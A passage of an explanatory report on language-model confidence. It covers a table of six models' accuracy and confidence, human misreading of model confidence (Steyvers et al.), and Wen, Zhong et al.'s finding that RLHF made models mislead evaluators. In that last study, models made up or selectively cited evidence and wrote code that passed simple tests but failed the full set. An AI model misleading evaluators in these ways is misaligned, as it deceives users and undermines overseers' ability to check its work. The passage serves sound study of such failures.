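| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. For five of the six models, stated confidence did not help identify the right answers. It had no detectable relation to correctness in GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and it was higher on wrong answers in Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o. In Fable 5, it correlated positively but weakly with correctness.

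GPT-5.6 Sol shows the difference between calibration and discrimination. It looks well calibrated overall because its average confidence was within a point of its accuracy, but its confidence didn't separate right matches from wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 did poorly on both calibration and discrimination. Its confidence also barely varied, so any correlation between confidence and correctness would have been hard to detect.

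Lee presents the work as a case study and warns against treating the figures as general error rates. All the responses concern the same three texts, so the correlations depend heavily on which text each model found easiest to place. Texts chosen to mislead tend to produce negative correlations, because a model that relies on the misleading cue becomes both more confident and more often wrong. The significance tests for the correlations treat matches from the same session as independent, although one wrong match causes at least one other. The weaker results, for Fable 5 and Gemini, are therefore especially uncertain. No group of people did the same task, so we don't know how hard it is.

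A model's stated confidence can be accurate on one kind of question and far off on another. Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points here, but on the commercial-model test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, its answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% were right about as often as that confidence implied.

Lee also told the models the true ages and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, even though it had the lowest accuracy and highest confidence in the blind test. A reader who judged the models by how thoughtfully they discussed their errors might have trusted the least accurate one.

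### What people think a model knows

Most users never see a model's answer probabilities, so they have to judge its confidence from its wording. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured how well people do this. They showed participants multiple-choice and short-answer questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgments with the models' internal confidence, which for multiple-choice questions came from token probabilities.

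The comparison measured two gaps between people and the models. The calibration gap is the difference in their confidence in the answers, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy and were worse than the models at picking out errors. The explanations left out useful information about uncertainty that was present in the models' probabilities.

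In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and whether they expressed low, medium or high confidence. People were more confident in the answers when the explanations sounded more confident. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, even when the extra text made the answers no more accurate. Both gaps shrank when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

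All of these models had been through post-training, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap post-training created. The effect of length suggests that preference training could widen the gap by making answers longer. If readers take length as a sign of accuracy, training that lengthens answers without adding information, as DPO did in Lambert's Tülu 3 example, can make a model more convincing without changing its answer probabilities.

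Wording that matches a model's internal confidence is also only as reliable as that confidence. If post-training has pushed nearly all answer probabilities close to 100%, wording that reports them faithfully will still mislead readers.

### RLHF and human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how preference training affects readers. They compared models before and after RLHF on reading questions from QuALITY and programming problems from APPS. Human evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct, and the researchers checked these verdicts against the known answers.

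After RLHF, the evaluators accepted more of the models' outputs, but the models were no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they judged to be right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 points on APPS. If half of a model's answers to the QuALITY reading questions were wrong, evaluators would accept about 12 more wrong answers for every 100 answers.

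On the reading questions, the RLHF models made up evidence or cited it selectively, and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and that could pass the evaluators' simple tests but fail the full set. Nobody trained the models to deceive, but RLHF rewards an error that evaluators miss as much as a correct answer.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors by probing the models' internal activations. Such probes had worked on models deliberately trained to mislead, but they didn't generalize to the errors that ordinary RLHF had made persuasive.

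This is stronger evidence about preference training than any comparison of public chatbots, because the researchers could compare the same model before and after RLHF. However, they measured the reader's confidence, not whether the model's own answer probabilities or stated confidence changed. The models were small by current standards, at about 7 billion parameters. Evaluators with more time or better tools would probably have caught more errors.

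In a domain with little training data, labelers' lack of knowledge could have the same effect as the time limit did here, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare topics with more and less training data.
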